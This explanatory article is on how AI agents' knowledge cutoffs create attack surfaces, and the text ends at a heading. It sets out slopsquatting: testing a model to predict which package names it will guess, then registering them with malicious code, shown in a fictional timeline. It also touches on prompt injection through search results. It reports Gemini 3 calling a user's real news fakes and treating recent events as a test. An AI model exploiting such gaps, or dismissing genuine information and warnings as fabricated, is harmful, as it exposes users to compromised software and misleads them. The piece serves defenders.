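# How knowledge cutoffs expose AI agents to attack

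## What a knowledge cutoff is and why an attacker can use it

A large language model is a program that has learned to continue text, and nearly everything it can state about the world comes from its training text. The knowledge cutoff is the date after which that text covers little or nothing, so training gives a model with an April 2026 cutoff no information about what a company released that September. An agent is a language model connected to tools, such as a shell (a program that runs typed commands), a browser or a package installer, that let it take actions. When an agent acts on out-of-date knowledge, some of its mistakes are predictable, and an attacker can prepare for them.

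### From training to retirement

Training adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine which word the model produces next. When training ends, the weights stop changing, and so does the model's stored knowledge, meaning what it can answer from its weights alone (research papers call this parametric knowledge). Telling the model something in conversation does not change the weights. The new fact is part of the model's input only for that task, unless the surrounding software saves it and supplies it again later.

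The reported cutoff is the date a developer states, and one model can have two of them. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, defines a "reliable knowledge cutoff" in *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) as the date through which a model's knowledge is most extensive and reliable. That date is February 2025 for Claude Haiku 4.5, but Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* gives July 2025 as the end of the same model's training data. The effective cutoff is the date up to which tests show that a model knows a given subject, and it can differ from both reported dates.

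Models reach the public months after their cutoff. After training a model on the bulk of its text, a developer trains it further on example instructions and human preference ratings, then tests it. Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026) lists both kinds of data for the Gemma 4 family. The delay varies widely. Claude Fable 5.1 has a cutoff of June 2026 and came out on 1 September. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives that model's cutoff as 30 April 2026, and AWS's *GPT-6 Astra* dates its launch on Amazon's cloud service to 8 September. Gemma 4 reached the European market in April 2026 with a cutoff of January 2025, so its knowledge was about fifteen months old at launch.

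People then use the model, often for years. Retraining is expensive, so developers mostly release new models and leave the old ones unchanged. Customers also have reason to keep using an old model, since a program tested with one model may behave differently with the next. OpenAI sells fixed versions, called snapshots, for this purpose. The cutoff in OpenAI's *GPT-4o* is 1 October 2023, and OpenAI plans to shut down the model's last snapshots on 14 January 2027, more than three years later. Claude Haiku 4.5 was still active in early December 2026, according to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*. A model whose weights anyone can download, such as Gemma, has no real end date, because anyone with a copy can keep running it.

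### What changes when a model can act

If a chatbot recommends a program that no longer exists, the person who tries to install it finds out. An agent acts on such information without a person checking it first. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) describes an agent as a system built on a language model that perceives its environment, keeps track of a task over many turns, carries out plans, and changes its environment through tools such as browsers, code interpreters, file systems and payment services. With these tools, an agent can install software, clone a code repository (copy a whole project from a hosting site), pay an invoice or send a file. Each of these actions needs a target, such as a package name, a web address or an account number. If the target comes from the model's stored knowledge, changes since the cutoff may have made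 it wrong.

Agents also work unsupervised for longer than they used to. Anthropic says in *Claude Fable 5.2* that the model can run loosely specified engineering work for days and coordinate more than a thousand subagents, which are agents that each do part of the job. A wrong package name chosen in the first hour of such a run could spread to the work of many subagents before anyone checks it. Xu, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) make the general point in *LLM agents security duality* that long chains of tool use can turn a small compromise into a failure of the whole task.

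The usual remedy for old knowledge is retrieval, which means fetching text from the web or a document store and adding it to the model's input. Many agents can do this but do not always do so, and some cannot. Anthropic's *Models overview* notes, for example, that an organisation's administrator can switch web search off. Search also lets in text from strangers, including pages that an attacker wrote to rank well in searches for a new product. Such a page may contain a prompt injection, which is text that the agent obeys as if it were an instruction from its user.

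### Four kinds of change after the cutoff

The simplest change is the appearance of a new person, product, package, organisation, law or event, which is called a post-cutoff entity for any model whose cutoff came before it. For GPT-6 Astra, one example is Claude Fable 5.1, released in September 2026. A model has no stored knowledge of a post-cutoff entity, but it can still produce a fluent answer by analogy with older things that have similar names. That answer may be a hallucination, meaning a confident output, such as a name or address, that corresponds to nothing real or to the wrong thing.

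Knowledge cutoffs also cause staleness, where something a model learned correctly from its training text has since become wrong. For years, programmers could set a parameter called "temperature" to control how random a model's output was. Anthropic removed it from the version of its programming interface dated 21 October 2026, and a request that includes it now returns an error. A model that learned from older code will still tend to include it.

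Sometimes a name changes owners. Suppose a software company lets its web address expire and a stranger buys it. The training text may include hundreds of pages that link to the address as the company's own, but an agent that follows one of those links will now reach the stranger's site. A known name can also become dangerous without a sale, for instance when a thief takes over the account of the programmer who maintains a popular package.

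Lastly, people withdraw things or find them unsafe. Anthropic retired Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 30 November 2026, and requests to it fail. A software version that tutorials recommended at the time of training may now have an entry in the CVE catalogue, the public list of known software vulnerabilities. The version still installs and runs, so its behaviour gives the agent no warning.

A knowledge cutoff doesn't cause every wrong name or version number. A model can also garble the name of a package that is ten years old and appears thousands of times in its training text. One way to identify an error caused by the cutoff is to ask whether it would disappear if the developer retrained the same model on text up to today. This matters to defenders because newer training text helps only with errors the cutoff caused. An attacker can ignore the distinction, since a garbled old name can be as useful to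 exploit as a guessed new one.

### When an outdated belief becomes an attack surface

Most of these errors are merely annoying, but an attacker can exploit an outdated belief when the error is predictable, the attacker can easily claim the mistaken target in advance, and the agent acts without checking.

Predictability matters because the attacker has to register the guessed name before an agent uses it. If a thousand agents each made a different wrong guess, registering one of those names would catch only one agent. If three hundred of them made the same guess, one registration could catch all three hundred, and the attacker wouldn't need to know who the victims are or when they will come.

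The second requirement depends on who controls the names. Nobody outside Anthropic can answer requests for Claude Sonnet 4.5, because Anthropic runs the service that receives them, so an agent that asks for the retired model only gets an error. But anyone can publish under any name that isn't taken in a package registry, a public index from which programmers install software by name, such as PyPI for Python or npm for JavaScript. Web addresses cost a few dollars a year, and accounts on code-hosting sites are usually free, so an attacker can squat on repository addresses too. Squatting means registering a name in advance because you expect others to request it by mistake. Security researchers use the term slopsquatting for squatting on package names that language models invented.

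Software with a known flaw fits this requirement only loosely. The agent installs the genuine package from its owner, so the attacker has nothing to register. The attacker instead prepares an exploit for the flaw, and if the flaw has been published, someone else may already have written one.

A check has to rely on something the attacker does not control. An agent might compare a package name with the one on the maker's official site, ask its user, or abstain, which means declining to answer or saying that it does not know. Confirming that the name exists is not enough, because the attacker can register it. Before that happens, the request fails and the agent learns that it guessed wrong. Afterwards, the installation succeeds, which looks like confirmation to the agent.

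### Why the errors are predictable

Developers publish their models' cutoffs, mostly to help customers. Anthropic and OpenAI put them in their documentation, and Google includes one in Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.6 Flash* model card (a short public description of the model). The EU's AI Act also requires every provider of a general-purpose model on the European market to publish a summary of the model's training content on a set template, as the European Commission's *General FAQ* explains. The requirement took effect on 2 August 2025, but providers have two more years to comply for models that were already on the market. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. Lawmakers wanted the summaries chiefly for copyright holders and others with rights in the data, but the template also includes a field for the latest date of data collection, where Google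 entered Gemma 4's cutoff.

Retirement dates are also public. OpenAI normally gives at least six months' notice before it retires a generally available model, and Anthropic gives at least 60 days. An attacker can therefore estimate when a model's knowledge stopped and how long customers will keep using it. Hiding cutoff dates would probably not help much, since anyone can ask a model about events from different dates and see when its correct answers become less frequent.

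Different models also learn from overlapping text, because their developers gather much of it from the same public web. A model learns from millions of published installation commands, for example, that a tool usually installs under its own name in lower case. Two models that learned from the same commands are likely to make similar guesses about a tool that neither has seen. A model may also pick up habits more directly, from text another model generated. Google, for example, used its Gemini 3 models to generate some of the training data for Gemma 4. One company's models often share a cutoff as well. All four models in Anthropic's current line-up have a listed cutoff of June 2026.

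The prediction is practical because the attacker can test it beforehand. Anyone with an account can put questions to the same model that the victim's agent uses, and a snapshot keeps that model's behaviour consistent between the test and the attack. With Claude Haiku 4.5, a thousand questions of 50 tokens (pieces of words) each, with answers of 200 tokens, would cost about $1.05, at $1 per million tokens of input and $5 per million of output. The answers will vary because models pick their words partly at random, but the attacker only has to count the names and register the few most common ones. Defenders can run the same test, and a company about to launch a product could register those names first.

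### An invented example, with dates

Suppose a start-up launches a database tool called Varnholt and publishes it on a package registry as "varnholt-db". The model, the tool and all the figures in this example are fictional.

| Date | Event | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| 31 January 2026 | The model's training text ends. | |
| 2 June 2026 | The developer releases the model and states its cutoff. | |
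| 7 September 2026 | The start-up launches Varnholt. | |
| 8 September 2026 | An attacker asks the model 200 times how to install Varnholt. In 130 answers the package name is "varnholt". | The error is predictable. |
| 8 September 2026, an hour later | The attacker finds that nobody owns "varnholt" on the registry, registers it, and uploads a working copy of the tool with a hidden script that steals passwords. | The attacker can cheaply claim the target in advance. |
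| 21 September 2026 | A programmer tells an agent to add Varnholt to a project. The agent installs "varnholt" from stored knowledge, and the script runs with the agent's permissions. | The agent acts without checking. |

The cutoff alone did no damage. In the seven months before the launch, the model's outdated knowledge didn't affect this project, and even after the launch the wrong name was harmless until somebody registered it. If the start-up had registered both names, the attacker would have had nothing to claim. The attacker might not have bothered if the model's guesses had been spread over fifty names. The agent would also have found the correct name, "varnholt-db", if it had opened the start-up's installation page.

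The script can also succeed without anything visibly going wrong, since the programmer asked for Varnholt and got a working copy. Chu observes that actions that are each authorised can combine to harm agent systems. Here, the agent had permission both to install packages and to read the passwords.

### Accident and attack

The agent would make the same mistake without an attacker. On 21 September it would ask for "varnholt", find that the registry has no such package, and look for the right name, which would waste a minute. Other accidents can cost the user money, as when an agent pays a supplier through an account that the supplier has closed, or applies a tax rule that parliament has replaced.

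An attacker prepares for an agent's error in advance, which changes both how often the error causes harm and how much. When an agent visits a wrong address by accident, the damage depends on what happens to be there, which is often nothing. An attacker picks the address because agents will visit it and decides what they find there. A user who expects an error message may tolerate a guess that goes wrong once in a thousand tasks. That rate may still be high enough for an attacker, who can register the name once and wait for every agent that makes the same guess.

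## Where a model's knowledge ends and how fast it goes out of date

The cutoff date in a developer's documentation describes the training text as a whole. To find out how recent a model's knowledge of a particular subject is, such as web frameworks or tax law, researchers have to measure the effective cutoff for that subject. They either check which dated version of a text the model predicts best or ask it about events whose dates they know.

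### Which version of a page the model predicts best

*Dated Data* (Cheng, Marone and colleagues, 2024) defines a model's effective cutoff for a resource, such as Wikipedia or the *New York Times*, as the date of the version that the model matches most closely. In one example, a person asks for tax advice from a model with an advertised cutoff of 2023, but the tax code in its training text dates mostly from 2022.

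They measured the match with perplexity, a standard score for how badly a model predicts a text. Text that closely resembles the training text scores low. The model assigns each token a probability given the tokens before it, and for N tokens with probabilities p₁ to p_N, the perplexity is exp(−(ln p₁ + … + ln p_N)/N). Perfect prediction gives a perplexity of 1, and a probability of one quarter for every token gives 4.

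Cheng and colleagues collected monthly versions of about 5,000 of the most frequently edited Wikipedia pages, from April 2016 to April 2023. They computed the perplexity of each version's first 512 tokens, discarded the most extreme scores, and averaged the rest by month. The month with the lowest average is the model's effective cutoff for Wikipedia. Newspaper articles don't change after publication, so for the *New York Times* they used 500 articles published each month and looked for the point where perplexity begins to rise.

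For some models, the test gave the expected result. Pythia, GPT-J and GPT-Neo were all trained on the Pile, a public collection of text that includes a March 2020 copy of Wikipedia, and all three had their lowest perplexity on pages from about that month. RedPajama's developers included a March 2023 copy, but the model best predicted the pages as they stood in mid-2019, almost four years earlier.

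Model size made little difference. Smaller versions of Pythia and LLaMA gave noisier curves, but the low point was in the same place. The test also needs little text. It found the same dates with 100 pages per month as with 5,000, and the results became unreliable only at 50.

### Old pages in new crawls

These models' training text is public, so Cheng and colleagues could search it for the cause. They looked through nearly four trillion tokens for passages resembling the Wikipedia pages and matched each passage to the closest monthly version of the page.

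Much of the old text came from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages released in dated snapshots. A snapshot's date is the date of the crawl, and many of the pages are much older. A snapshot from 2023 contains 2016 versions of Wikipedia articles, because other websites copied the articles that year and never updated them. A developer who adds a new snapshot to update a model's knowledge therefore also adds more old text. In RedPajama's training data, over 80% of the Wikipedia documents were versions from before 2023.

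The other cause is imperfect removal of duplicates. Developers try to delete repeated pages, but their filters mostly compare characters, so a copy with a trivial difference can get through. C4's developers kept only one instance of any three-sentence passage, but Cheng and colleagues still found two copies of the same document in the dataset that differed only in their white space. RefinedWeb's developers excluded Wikipedia's own site, but a Falcon model trained only on RefinedWeb still matched Wikipedia as of about January 2020 because the dataset included copies from other sites.

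Removing duplicates from training data can also make a model's effective cutoff earlier. The Pile's makers deliberately included three copies of their March 2020 Wikipedia data. Cheng and colleagues tested a version of Pythia trained on the Pile with duplicates removed, including those extra copies, and found that its effective cutoff had moved earlier.

All of this concerns models from 2024 or earlier. The makers of today's leading models don't publish their training text, so outsiders can't tell how far they have fixed the problem. Perplexity is also an indirect measure of what a model knows, because a model that best predicts the 2019 wording of an article may still answer correctly about events in 2022.

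Still, the finding complicates the previous section's test of whether an error would disappear if the developer retrained the model on text up to today. Suppose a software library renamed its installation command in 2024, after ten years of tutorials with the old name. A model with a 2026 cutoff has both names in its training text, and the old one may be far more common. Retraining on newer text would help only slowly, as tutorials with the new name accumulate. The same imbalance may be one reason coding models choose software versions that are older than their cutoffs would explain.

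### Asking about dated events

Measuring perplexity requires the probability of every token, which commercial services often don't provide, but asking questions works with any model. *LLMLagBench* (Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,713 questions about news events from 2021 to 2025, roughly seven for each week.

The researchers grouped about 80,000 news items by story and had a language model propose about 8,400 questions. People then removed every question that a model could answer without having read the news, such as one about the date of a public holiday or the winner of a race the year before. They kept, for example, a question about the date the actor Adan Canto died. The same language model scored each answer from 0 (no match with the correct answer) to 2 (full match), and its scores agreed well with those of two human annotators on a sample of 500 questions.

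Yes-or-no questions can be a poor test of a model's cutoff because the answers can be easy to guess. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) examined questions that Dai and colleagues had generated from news reports and found that even weak classifiers could answer more than 80% of the yes-or-no ones correctly. News reports cover things that happened far more often than things that didn't, so the wording tends to give the answer away. Correct guesses could make it look as if a model's training data covered events long after its cutoff.

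Pęzik and colleagues put the scores in date order and looked for change points, the dates at which the average score shifts. Their algorithm divides the sequence into segments, adds up how far the scores lie from their segment's average, and adds a penalty for every cut. It chooses the cuts that give the lowest total. With scores of 2, 2, 1, 2, 0, 0, 0, 1, squared distances and a penalty of 1, for example, the average without a cut is 1 and the total is 6. A cut in the middle reduces the sum of the distances to 1.5, for a total of 2.5. The best pair of cuts reduces the sum to 0.75, but the two penalties raise the total to 2.75. The algorithm therefore keeps one cut, and its date is the estimated cutoff.

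They compared the results with the dates that developers published and with the dates that the models gave when asked. Seven of the 35 models show the range:

| Model | Developer's date | Model's own answer | Measured change points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (August 2024 version) | October 2023 | October 2023 | October 2023 |
| Grok 4 | November 2024 | late 2023 | November 2024, January 2025 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | January 2025 | April 2024 | February 2023, December 2024 |
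| Gemma 3 27B | August 2024 | November 2023 | February 2023, May 2024 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | December 2023 | December 2023 | February 2023, September 2023 |
| Kimi K2 | July 2025 | April 2025 | February 2023, January 2025 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | July 2024 | September 2021 | September 2023 |

Developers had published a cutoff date for 23 of the models. For 17 of these, the last measured change point came before that date, usually by a few months but by about a year and a half for Cohere's Command R+. The models' own answers about their cutoffs were worse, with 17 earlier than the developer's date, six the same and none later. Asking a model is therefore a poor way to find its cutoff, since the answer tends to be too early.

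One likely reason for the early change points is that people keep writing about an event for years after it happens. If something happened in March and a model's training text ends that April, the text includes only the first few weeks of articles, encyclopedia entries and forum posts about it. Similarly, the name of a software tool released just before the cutoff may appear in the training text only a handful of times, which may not be enough for the model to learn it correctly.

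### How accuracy falls

Accuracy often slips well before the cutoff and then collapses. Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 1.25 out of 2 on events up to February 2023, 0.93 from then until December 2024, and 0.05 afterwards. Gemma 3 27B fell from 1.11 to 0.88 to 0.13. Grok 4 showed almost no early decline, holding at about 1.7 from 2021 until late 2024.

Pęzik and colleagues suggest that the early change points mark separate phases of training, for example a first round of text up to early 2023 and a thinner supplement later. But in their table, eleven models from nine developers, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral and Amazon, have a change point dated either 19 or 26 February 2023. It seems unlikely that nine companies ended a training phase in the same fortnight. The questions may become harder at that point, or something may have changed in the web text that all these companies collect.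 The algorithm also fits only flat segments, so a decline spread over two years would appear as one or two sudden steps.

How a model responds when it can't answer correctly matters more for security than its score. Every model had instructions to write "I don't know" if it did not know the answer. Claude Sonnet 4 declined 28.7% of the questions in its first period, 46.8% in the second and 95.1% in the third. If each refusal scored zero, the model averaged about 1.75 on the questions it answered in each of the first two periods, so its lower overall score in the second would come entirely from declining more often.

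After its change point, GPT-OSS-120B declined only 32% of the questions, and by the same arithmetic it scored about 0.28 out of 2 on the ones it answered. Gemma 3 4B, a small model that can run on a laptop, declined 13%. Both mostly gave wrong answers about events they had never seen, despite an instruction in the prompt not to speculate. A coding agent in the middle of a task usually has no such instruction, so an attacker would probably see lower refusal rates in practice.

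There is less evidence on how cutoffs differ between subjects. *Dated Data* shows that the effective cutoff depends on how many old copies of a resource are in circulation, which suggests that heavily copied material, such as encyclopedia articles, could lag further behind than news. The LLMLagBench questions come entirely from English-language news, about two thirds of them from four British outlets. A model could correctly answer questions about celebrity deaths from the spring of 2026 and still have no record of a software package released at the same time. Measuring the cutoff for package and repository names would require a similar test with questions about software releases.

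In one example from a specialised field, Pęzik and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 70B, indirectly, whether a factory worker with a certain level of lead in the blood needed medical intervention. The model used older American thresholds, and its answer expressed no uncertainty, although the European Union had adopted a stricter limit in February 2024, two months after the model's reported cutoff. The question contained no date or mention of recent events, so nothing in it indicated that the answer might have changed.

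### Refusals can hide knowledge

A drop in correct answers does not prove that the knowledge is missing. Developers train many models to decline questions about events after a stated date, and a model can decline even when its weights contain some information about the event.

Paleka and colleagues found a possible example in GPT-4o, whose three dates in the table above are the same. When asked when Joe Biden met Xi Jinping in 2023, the model answered that it had no public record of such a meeting. The researchers then added a line to the system prompt, the instructions that the model receives before the conversation, stating that its cutoff was November 2023. This time the model gave the correct date, 15 November, which is six weeks after its reported cutoff. They caution that it could have guessed, since newspapers were already discussing a visit in October. But GPT-4o also declined 99%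 of the LLMLagBench questions after its change point, so its measured cutoff may partly reflect where its developer taught it to stop answering.

Paleka and colleagues also note that a reported cutoff may cover only the main body of training text. Human preference ratings collected later can add small amounts of newer information to the weights. They recommend a margin of a few months for anyone who needs to be sure that a fact is missing from a model's weights. The only strict limit is the release date, because most developers don't change a model's weights after that. An attacker who needs a product that is certainly missing from the weights can wait for one that launches after the model does. Newer facts can then reach the model only through its input. Anthropic, for instance, reportedly put the result of the 2024 American presidential election into the system prompt of its Claude app.

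### Cutoffs and release dates of recent models

The time between cutoff and release is the minimum age of a model's knowledge on its first day of use. Anthropic lists a June 2026 cutoff for Claude Fable 5.2. For the older Claude Fable 5, which came out on 9 June, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5* gives a cutoff of January 2026. The software directory TrustList's *GPT-6.2 Astra* gives that model a cutoff of 18 May 2026, and Rojas (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*, reports its release on 17 November. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported on 3 September that its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, went first to a limited group of organisations. The table gives the time from cutoff to release in rounded months, counted from the end of the cutoff month where the developer names only a month.

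| Model | Reported cutoff | Release | Months from cutoff to release | Months from cutoff to 5 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | June 2026 | by 20 November 2026 | under 5 | 5 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | June 2026 | 1 September 2026 | 2 | 5 |
| Claude Fable 5 | January 2026 | 9 June 2026 | 4 | 10 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 18 May 2026 | 17 November 2026 | 6 | 7 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 30 April 2026 | 3 September 2026 | 4 | 7 |
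| Gemma 4 | January 2025 | April 2026 | 14 to 15 | 22 |

A newer model does not always have newer knowledge. Claude Fable 5.2 has the same listed cutoff as Claude Fable 5.1. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra eleven weeks after GPT-6 Astra but moved the cutoff forward by only 18 days, so the newer model's knowledge was two months older at launch than its predecessor's had been. Paleka and colleagues observed in 2025 that cutoffs were getting closer to release dates. Claude Fable 5.1, released two months after its cutoff, fits that trend, but GPT-6.2 Astra does not.

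The gap also grows after launch. Anthropic has promised not to retire Claude Fable 5.1 before 1 September 2027, when its knowledge will be 14 months old.

### A half-life for facts

How much of that knowledge will be wrong depends on the type of fact. The boiling point of water is safe, while the latest version number of a popular library may be out of date within weeks. A half-life puts this into numbers. If half of all facts of some type change within h months, and the rate of change stays constant, then the chance that any one of them has changed after t months is

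1 − 2^(−t/h)

The formula follows from the constant rate. After h months half the facts are unchanged, after another h months half of those, and so on, which leaves a share of 2^(−t/h). With a half-life of 24 months, about 2.8% of the facts that are still right go wrong each month. The other half-lives in this table are equally arbitrary choices for comparison:

| Half-life | Changed after 6 months | After 12 months | After 18 months |
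|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 50% | 75% | 88% |
| 24 months | 16% | 29% | 41% |
| 10 years | 3% | 7% | 10% |

Anyone can estimate a half-life from a sample. If a company checks 200 download addresses that were correct a year ago and finds that 20 have changed, the share that changed is 10%, and solving the formula for h gives a half-life of about 79 months.

The age of a model's knowledge should be counted from its effective cutoff. GPT-OSS-120B came out in August 2025, about 13 months after its reported cutoff. For facts with a half-life of 24 months, the formula gives a 31% chance of change over that time. Counting from the change point that Pęzik and colleagues measured, the knowledge was 23 months old at release and the chance was 49%.

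The risk of error also grows with the number of facts a task relies on. If an agent relies on five independent facts, each with a half-life of 24 months, and its knowledge is a year old, the chance that at least one has changed is 1 − 2^(−5 × 12/24), or about 82%. The chance is higher for long unsupervised runs, which rely on many more facts.

### Where the half-life misleads

The rate of change is rarely constant. Software changes in batches, on release days. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5.1, three changes broke existing programs at once, including one that returns an error for any request that forces the model to use a tool. A programmer whose knowledge of that interface was correct on the last day of August was wrong about three things on the first of September. A long-run average can still be accurate, but it hides that every agent with the old knowledge begins to fail on the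 same day.

Some changes have dates set in advance. Anthropic has promised not to retire Claude Fable 5.1 before September 2027. Because the chance of retirement is close to zero until then and could rise quickly afterward, a single half-life can't describe both periods.

The formula also does not cover anything that first appeared after the cutoff, because it gives only the chance that a once-correct fact has changed.

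The biggest problem is that the half-life describes a fact picked at random, while an attacker chooses which fact to exploit. Imagine 1,000 software tools whose web addresses change hands so rarely that the half-life is 20 years. After one year, about 34 of the addresses have changed. An agent that needs one of the 1,000 has a 3.4% chance of holding an outdated address, which a user might accept. But an attacker can go through the list and find the 34, which are wrong in every model whose cutoff came before the change. The attacker can then look for one that is for sale and that many agents still visit.

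## The date a model assumes and its decision to look things up

An agent that looked up an address before using it would often learn that the address had changed. To do this, the agent needs some idea of today's date, must infer from the date that some of its stored knowledge may be stale, and must then run a search instead of relying on its weights. If any step fails, the agent uses the old address.

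A model has no clock. Some developers put the current date in the system prompt, as Meta does for Llama 3, and some agents can call a clock tool. Without such help, the model has to infer the date from its training text. The inferred date will usually be too early, because people use a model only after its training ends.

### Two ways to measure a model's current year

*Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues at Stanford, 2026) uses a grammar-based test and a direct question to measure the date a model assumes.

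The grammar test measures the probability a model gives each possible next word after "In 2015 there". "Was" and "were" place 2015 in the past, while "is", "are" and "will" place it in the present or future. The test covers every year from 1950 to 2050, and the model's tense-based year is the first for which the past forms are less likely than the other three words. For instance, if the past forms were more likely for every year through 2022 but less likely for 2023, the tense-based year would be 2023. On average, the five words took up over 90% of the probability in each of the 13 models tested.

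For the other test, they asked for the current year in ten ways, such as requesting a story that starts with the year, and averaged the answers.

The 13 models in the grammar test were base models, which have had the main round of training but not the later training on example instructions. The years estimated from their use of tense missed the end of their training data by 0.85 years on average. The perplexity method from *Dated Data* was off by 2.71 years for the same models. The comparison is a little unfair to the perplexity method, which dates only the version of Wikipedia in a model's training data.

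### How a model learns each year

The tense-based year comes from the way people write. An article from 2018 uses "was" for a 2015 election and "will be" for a 2020 one. A model trained on enough articles learns roughly the year in which the past tense gives way to the future.

The researchers could check this with OLMo 2, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, because its training data is public. OLMo 2's main training has two stages that use different text. Between the end of the first stage and the end of the second, the tense-based year moved from 2021 to 2023 for the smaller model they tested and from 2022 to 2024 for the larger one. They also counted how often each verb followed "In [year] there" in the training text, and found that the switch in tense moved from 2020 in the first stage to 2024 in the second.

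The direct answer comes from the later training on instructions. Before that training, the smaller model's answers averaged 2011 across the ten wordings, with a standard deviation of 15 years. Afterwards, it answered 2023 to every wording. The researchers then repeated the instruction training with altered data. When they removed every example containing a number of 1000 or more, which removed all the years, the model answered 2021 to nine wordings and gave no year for the other. When they added 200 to every year in the data, it answered 2223. The training therefore taught the model to give one consistent answer, and the years in the data determined which one.

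The two years also seem to depend on different parts of the model. In the larger OLMo 2 model, van Adrichem and colleagues found a single direction in the activations (the numbers a model computes as it reads) that controls the verb tense. Copying the value along that direction from a sentence about one year into a sentence about another usually changed the tense to match the first year. They found no common mechanism for the direct question. When they disabled small parts of the model, which parts mattered most depended on the question's wording.

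With both methods, the year that a model assumes after instruction training is within about a year of the end of its training data. Unless told the date, then, a model tends to assume that little time has passed since its cutoff. A better guess would be a year or more, given how long models stay in use.

### What happens when the prompt states the date

Van Adrichem and colleagues also tried to correct the model's assumed date by telling it the year. They repeated both tests with "The current year is" and a year in the system prompt, using each of the 351 years from 1900 to 2250. For this they used a version of the smaller OLMo 2 model that they had trained to expect such a line. The direct answer matched the stated year in 94.6% of cases, but the tense-based year matched in only 1.7%, about six of the 351.

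They found the same split in several newer models, though not in all of them:

| Model | Direct answer matched | Tense-based year matched |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 1B, trained with a date line | 94.6% | 1.7% |
| OLMo 2 1B, trained without one | 50.7% | 1.4% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 98.6% | 31.1% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 29.6% | 25.6% |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 100% | 1.1% |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 100% | 53.3% |

The test counts only exact matches, but near misses don't explain the OLMo 2 result, because the tense-based year stayed between 2019 and 2030 whatever year the prompt stated.

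Most of the 351 years are also far from any date a real agent would encounter. An agent with data up to 2023 needs to accept that it is 2026, not 1900 or 2223. The researchers give detailed results for eight target years, and only 2029 is a few years after the training data. The tense-based year did match for 2029, so a stated date may work better over the short gaps that matter in practice.

Other methods of changing the year also tended to affect only the direct answer or only the tense-based year. Instruction training on shifted years easily changed the direct answer, but the tense-based year exactly matched only one of the eight targets. Editing specific weights could change either year, but an edit aimed at one barely changed the other.

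The study did not test whether either year affects an agent's decision to search. It does show that a correct answer to "what year is it?" is weak evidence that the rest of the model's output fits that year, so a developer who checks an agent by asking it the date could easily be misled.

### The most recent winner

Van Adrichem and colleagues also tried to work out the model's year from its knowledge of recurring events. They chose 18 facts with a "most recent" answer, such as the last Winter Olympics host, the latest Nobel laureate in physics and the newest British prime minister. They worded each in three ways. A model that names PyeongChang as the latest Winter Olympics host gives an answer that was right from 2018 to 2021.

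OLMo 2's base models gave an answer that was current at their cutoff, around 2023, for only 4% of prompts. They gave a real but older answer for 81% and invented one for the remaining 15%. After instruction training, the models declined to answer 54% of the prompts, gave the answer current at their cutoff for 25% and invented an answer for 5%, which leaves about 16% with an older answer.

The cutoff probably didn't cause these errors, because the correct answers dated from before it. A more likely cause is that the training data contains more text about older answers than newer ones, as with renamed installation commands. Newer training data would not fix this, because there would always be the least text about the newest winner. An agent that relies on its memory for the "latest" of anything may therefore be more out of date than its cutoff suggests.

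### Gemini 3 and the year 2025

BusinessGhana's *Gemini 3 refused to believe it was 2025 and hilarity ensued*, a reprint of a TechCrunch article, reports that Google gave the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy access to Gemini 3 a day before its public launch in November 2025. The model's training data ended in 2024, and it insisted that the year was still 2024. Karpathy told it that the date was 17 November 2025 and showed it news articles, images and search results. Gemini 3 accused him of trying to trick it with AI-generated fakes and listed the details in the images that supposedly gave them away.

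Karpathy then noticed that he had forgotten to turn on the model's search tool. Once he turned it on, the model looked up the news, accepted the date and apologised. Digital Watch's *Gemini 3 struggles to accept the year 2025* gives the same sequence of events.

This account of a single conversation comes from the person who had it, and Google may have changed the model's behavior since. Some caution was reasonable, because a user can forge a news article, and an agent that treats everything in its input as true is vulnerable to prompt injection. Gemini 3's mistake was assigning the claim too low a probability. A model with training data up to 2024 will be used almost entirely in 2025 or later, so a user who says it is 2025 is probably right.

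Other users saw similar reasoning in ordinary work. The writer of a newsletter about AI asked the model to edit a non-fiction piece on recent events. According to *Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated*, a post on the forum LessWrong, the summary of the model's reasoning described the piece as "a purely fictional scenario" set in 2025. In February 2026, another user reported that the model had searched, found pages dated 2026, and reasoned about whether they were satire or part of a test. Its final answers were nearly always reasonable, but a lot of its reasoning treated the present as hypothetical.

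An agent that treats recent dates as a sign of fakery could ignore real security warnings. If a package's maintainers warn that an attacker has taken over their account, for example, the agent might decide the warning is fake and install the package.

### ChatGPT, Perplexity and the capture of Maduro

On 3 January 2026, American forces captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro, in a raid on Caracas. A few hours later, shortly before 9 a.m. in New York, Wired asked the free default versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini the same question about the raid. It also asked Perplexity, a search service built on language models.

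ChatGPT replied "That didn't happen", said that Maduro was still in power, and suggested that sensational headlines or social media misinformation had confused the user. According to the extracts in Slashdot's *The US Invaded Venezuela and Captured Nicolás Maduro*, Perplexity also rejected the question's premise, saying that Maduro remained president "as of late 2025" and that contrary claims probably came from misinformation or hypothetical scenarios.

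The other two services got it right, as Marcus also notes in *Why ChatGPT can’t be trusted with breaking news*. Claude's answer is the most useful for comparison. Wired's *The US Invaded Venezuela and Captured Nicolás Maduro. ChatGPT Disagrees* reports that Claude first said it had no information about any such event, then searched the web and described it correctly. Claude's stored knowledge didn't help either, but Claude treated that as a reason to search.

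### Was the cutoff to blame?

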